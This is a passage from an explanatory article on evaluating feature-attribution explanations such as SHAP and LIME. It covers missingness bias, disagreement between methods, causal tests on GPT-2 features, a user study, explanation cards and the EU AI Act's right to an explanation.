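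They call this systematic shift missingness bias. To measure it, they compare the share of inputs the model assigns to each class before and after removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match. Suppose a model labels half of the complete scans as tumours but only 20% of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19. Because the measure compares only totals, it would be zero if masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy.

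Text has the same problem. Deleting a word shortens the sentence and moves the words after it, while a placeholder may be a word the model rarely saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal studied such off-distribution inputs in 2021. Sridhar and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that explanations commonly reflect artefacts of the removal instead of the model's reasoning. They also list the three among researchers who retrain or fine-tune models to handle incomplete inputs.

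Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a remedy that needs less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and corrects only its outputs. MCal replaces z, the list of class scores the model gives a masked input, with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected scores recover, as well as possible, the class the model gave the complete input. For a two-class model, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and fitting them cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

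On one of three tabular medical datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002. Retraining the model on masked inputs left a bias of about 0.006 on each of the three. It left a bias of only 0.0007 on brain scans, but 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions, where the model was the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, since a correction as simple as MCal can remove it.

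They also report that LIME and SHAP gave better explanations of the corrected model. They measured sufficiency, meaning here whether the top features alone maintain the model's confidence in its original prediction. This evidence is weak because they had fitted the correction to recover the original prediction from masked inputs, so the corrected model would tend to do better on this test even if the feature ranking stayed the same.

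The version of MCal that removed the most bias can also give credit to an unused feature. It fits a separate correction for each share of masked features, such as 10% or 20%. Masking a feature that the model ignores doesn't change z, but it increases the masked share, so a different correction may be applied, which can change the final output. Using a single correction for all shares avoids this problem.

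### Agreement between methods

Many users have no measure of faithfulness and compare several explanations instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

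Among the interviewees, 21 counted different top features as disagreement between explanations, 19 counted opposite signs, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Almost none compared the scores themselves, and all but one considered scores from different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, incomparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If one lists salary, debts and age, and the other lists salary, age and home ownership, their feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. These figures need to be compared with chance, because two random lists of five features out of ten have an average feature agreement of 0.5.

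They applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

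Some of these conflicts may not be real contradictions. Cleo's income had a positive score against one baseline and a negative score against another, and both scores were exact. A difference in baselines may also explain why one interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted under only one of them. Before choosing between two explanations, a user should check whether they use the same reference value and imputation rule.

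Agreement between explainers doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful. If f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1 that f doesn't use, any two accurate estimates of conditional Shapley values will give x2 half the credit. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also shows how developers can train a model to control how much explainers disagree about it. If two explainers agree because the model was trained to make them agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

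### Tests with a known answer

A researcher who already knows which features a model uses can check an explanation directly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on simple text classifiers. Knowing which features generated the data isn't enough, because a trained model may use others, as the 16-feature example showed.

Nobody knows the complete answer for large neural networks, but researchers can change a network's internal state and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity in one layer as a list of 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text.

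They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's distance from its average by the local slope. To test the resulting scores, they increased 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how far each increase shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

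| Probe and method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, well above their correlations with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that they have found the features with causal effects.

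The experiment is a hard test of the scores because they explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. SHAP's low correlations show that a feature can affect a probe's output without affecting GPT-2's in the same way. They don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, since it calculates exact Shapley values for a linear probe. The difference matters because researchers often explain a probe to learn about the model.

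The linear probe's result for direction also has a simpler cause. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value for one review is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value in that review and its background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these SHAP values over 2,000 reviews, using 100 others from the same dataset as the background. A feature should have nearly the same average in both groups, so the difference between the two averages is mostly sampling error, and the sign of the averaged SHAP value is close to arbitrary. The probe's weights keep their signs, which explains why they predicted direction better.

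Scores for individual reviews avoid this averaging. In a further test on 100 reviews, the researchers switched off features one at a time and counted only those active in the review. The individual SHAP values did better on the direction of the effect, with an average correlation of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. The averaged values did better on the size of the effect, clearly so with the neural probe (0.37 against 0.08). The better choice therefore depends on whether a user wants to know which way a feature pushes the output or how much it matters.

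Xie and Al-Moubayed also built 100 pairs of sentences with a known cause for the change in sentiment. They either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked how often a feature whose activity had changed got a higher score than one whose activity hadn't. Guessing would give 50%. SHAP reached 79% for additions but only 52% for deletions, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

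They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect. Another possible reason is that a deletion sets some features to zero. Most features are zero in most reviews, so a feature at zero is close to its average, and its SHAP value is close to zero.

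## What do people learn from these explanations in practice?

A deletion curve compares an explanation with a model without human readers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect the people who read them. Their 37 participants decided whether cases such as loan applications and card payments were risky, and completed 3,735 reviews across five datasets.

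For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the case's data and a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute Shapley values. The chart came with short phrases generated from the scores, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants made a decision, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The explanations used eight versions of Shapley values, which differed only in how they filled in withheld features.

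### One estimator for eight definitions

Different versions of Shapley values often come from different algorithms, so comparing them can mix up the effects of the definition and of estimation errors. If conditional values came from a noisier algorithm than marginal ones, for example, participants might react to the noise. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of neural network to estimate all eight versions. The network takes a case and returns all its scores at once. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted squared error, averaged over the dataset, and only v(S) changes between versions.

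Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked each network against a KernelSHAP run that used the same definition and many samples. On average, the two agreed on the top feature 90% of the time for a zero baseline and 80% for marginal values, but only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. The researchers conclude that the differences between versions reflect the definitions and not estimation errors. That conclusion is hard to accept for the conditional and counterfactual versions, because participants must often have seen the wrong feature at the top.

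### Confidence rose, but accuracy didn't

The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version to giving no explanation, and those for clarity compare each version to the average explanation.

| Version | Source of the withheld values | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
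| Mean baseline | Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in a range, equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Rows of the data | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Each feature's own distribution, independently | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Rows similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
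| Filtered conditional | Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the joint-marginal version's odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 77% of the time with one (a small loss) to 87% (a useful improvement).

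There is also reason to expect little improvement, because participants had to judge the case rather than the model. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows the model's actual reason, so it can help only readers who know the subject well enough to recognise that the reason is bad. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and for each dataset, at most 38% of participants claimed to know the subject.

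Conditional values raised confidence the most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If 50% of reviews without an explanation had the highest confidence rating, 61% of reviews with conditional values would have it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a system's output. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with automation bias, but a more direct test would be whether explanations made participants agree with the model more often when it was wrong.

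Joint-marginal values did best on clarity, with an odds ratio of 1.52. Their advantage over ordinary marginal values (1.18) is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. Joint-marginal values differ from marginal values by also ignoring the correlations among the withheld features, but the two give identical scores for any additive model, and their scores largely agreed in the study. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to understand. But participants found a zero baseline the least clear, although it is also true to the model in the sense that it gives unused features no credit.

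The researchers also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted participants' ratings. The measures included deletion and insertion scores, stability under small changes to the input, and sparsity. Sparsity was calculated as the sum of the features' absolute scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so lower values mean sparser explanations. For example, scores of (4, 0, 0, 0) give 1 and scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 2. No quality measure was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. But participants never saw more than four features, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer long lists to short ones.

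Given these results, a developer can't cite a good deletion score as evidence that an explanation will be clear to its readers. Deletion scores may still measure faithfulness, because participants couldn't see inside the model and could have found an explanation clear even if it misdescribed the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such measures only to debug explanations.

Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, and one of the datasets is proprietary. The team has published the measurements from the reviews, so others can check the analysis. The study covers only risk models that use tabular data, and the researchers caution that results may differ for images and text. It also leaves out causal Shapley values and those restricted to realistic inputs, which they consider too slow for live decisions.

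### What counts as one feature?

The eight versions explained the same list of features, but someone has to choose that list. Suppose a lender's model awards 60 points to applicants who have a high salary, low card debt and low loan debt, and 0 to everyone else. If we compare an applicant who has all three with a baseline applicant who has none, each feature has a Shapley value of 20. If we then treat the two kinds of debt as one feature, salary's score rises from 20 to 30 and debt's total falls from 40 to 30, although both sets of scores are exact and the model, the applicant and the baseline haven't changed.

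In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how such choices affect SHAP, using survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they grouped ages into ranges and retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Using fewer ranges lowered age's average score. Merging the race categories into two, one group and everyone else, also lowered the average score of race, whichever group the researchers singled out.

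A move of 20 places is possible with only eight features because the researchers split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, which SHAP scores separately. For race, they added up the scores of its columns. This sum can differ from the score race would get as a single feature, just as the two debts above get 40 points when we add their separate scores but 30 when we score them together.

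Because Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each set of ranges, some of the changes in the scores are probably faithful. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and a model adds one point for each year of age. The average age is 50, so a 30-year-old gets a marginal score of −20 and a 49-year-old gets −1. If the developer replaces ages with two ranges, 20 to 50 and 50 to 80, the retrained model must give everyone in the younger range the same number of points. The best choice is 35, the average age in that range, so both people get −15. The new scores correctly describe a model that can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old.

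A low score for a grouped feature is weak evidence about a model that uses the original values. To compare two explanations, a reader needs to know how the developer defined the features for the model and for the explanation.

### Explanation cards

Even with this information, people can draw the wrong conclusions from a score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports. Its explanation cards supplement the usual output with instructions for reading the explanation and information about how stable it is for similar inputs.

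In their medical example, a model predicts heart disease. A doctor sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and values around zero for 53-year-olds. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That would be correct for an additive model, but in other models a change in age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. In one case, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but the model would have predicted a lower risk for the patient if they were older.

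The card describes only patients similar to the one in question. The provider finds the 50 nearest patients in the data and reports the range of each feature among them, such as 29 to 62 for age. For each feature, a plot shows the group's SHAP values, a curve fitted to them, and two dotted lines. For age, the provider draws the dotted lines as follows.

1. Take one patient, vary the age across the group's range while keeping everything else fixed, and record the model's outputs as a curve.
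2. Shift the curve up or down until it passes through that patient's SHAP value for age.
3. Repeat this for every patient in the group, then draw the highest and lowest values that the curves reach at each age.

If the dotted lines are close together, the SHAP values roughly show how the prediction changes with age, as a sentence on the card explains. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't read the SHAP values that way.

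This extra information can distinguish models that have the same scores. For example, the product x1·x2 and the average (x1 + x2)/2 have the same scores at (1, 1) when the group contains all four combinations of −1 and 1. For the average, the shifted curves for x1 coincide, so there is no gap between the dotted lines. For the product, they are at −1.5 and 1.5.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a group's SHAP values can justify an additive summary of the model. Suppose each feature's score differs from a curve that depends only on that feature by a mean squared deviation of at most ε. The scores add up to the output minus a constant, so the sum of the d curves plus that constant approximates the output. In the worst case, all d deviations are equal, and the mean squared error is d²ε. With ten features and a typical deviation of 0.01 in each score, the typical error in the output is at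 most 0.1.

The same heart disease model produced a narrow gap for one patient and a wide one for another, so a provider has to check each case. The dotted lines also cover only the patients in the group. Another patient within the same ranges could respond differently, and changing someone's age while keeping their maximum heart rate fixed may create an unrealistic patient. If the doctor only wants to know how age affects this patient's prediction, they can find out directly by running the model at several ages.

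A second card is for people whose loan application a model has refused. It replaces the scores with a suggested change that would lead to approval and a list of what could make the suggestion fail. In the example, the applicant would be approved if she put 100 German marks into a savings account and didn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might alter the result. Ben, whose lender cited his lack of a home, would have learned from a card like this that buying a house wouldn't help.

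### The right to an explanation in EU law

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. Under Article 86, people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*).

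The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Günther and colleagues note that data protection law already requires some explanation of fully automated decisions.

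They suggest that a provider could give the deployer a card under Article 13, and that the deployer could use it to write the explanation required by Article 86. Article 86 allows this but doesn't require it, and doesn't mention feature scores, imputation rules or a test of faithfulness. The main elements of a decision may also include what a human employee did with the model's output, which a card doesn't cover. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, sets a more demanding goal in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A card that states its limits is more useful for this than a list of scores.

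It is less clear when these rules take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, reports that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, which predates the amendment, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. People may therefore already have the right, while providers don't yet have the duties that would help deployers respect it. However, the postponed sections also contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

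### Cards and checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Authors would state the model and output they explain, how they define features, the baseline or background data, the value function and the sampling method. They would also report which mathematical properties the scores have, the likely estimation error, and any known weaknesses that apply. The other two items are a measure of faithfulness or stability, and a check that randomising the model's parameters or its training labels changes the scores.

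Their example is a credit-risk model with 14 features. The entry states that the scores are marginal Shapley values, computed exactly with 1,000 rows of background data, and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher could use these details to reproduce the scores or work out why a second analyst got different ones, but a refused applicant would probably learn little from the details.

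Günther and colleagues instead design each card for the person who has to act on a prediction. The cards could work well with the checklist, which requires the imputation rule and the background data, since the SHAP card as they describe it includes neither. A study could also complete all ten checklist items without establishing whether one patient's SHAP values show how that patient's prediction would change with age, which is what the card is for.

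Neither paper reports a test with users. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how people interpret explanations and whether cards reduce their mistakes. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They leave open which mathematical properties people want an explanation to have, and whether those properties make it more useful.

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is a reason to test the cards before relying on them, because a more detailed explanation could also raise confidence without improving decisions. Researchers could give doctors the same SHAP values with and without a card, then ask them how the prediction would change if the patient were older. Cases where the dotted lines are far apart would be the most useful, because a doctor who has understood the card should decline to answer from the SHAP values.
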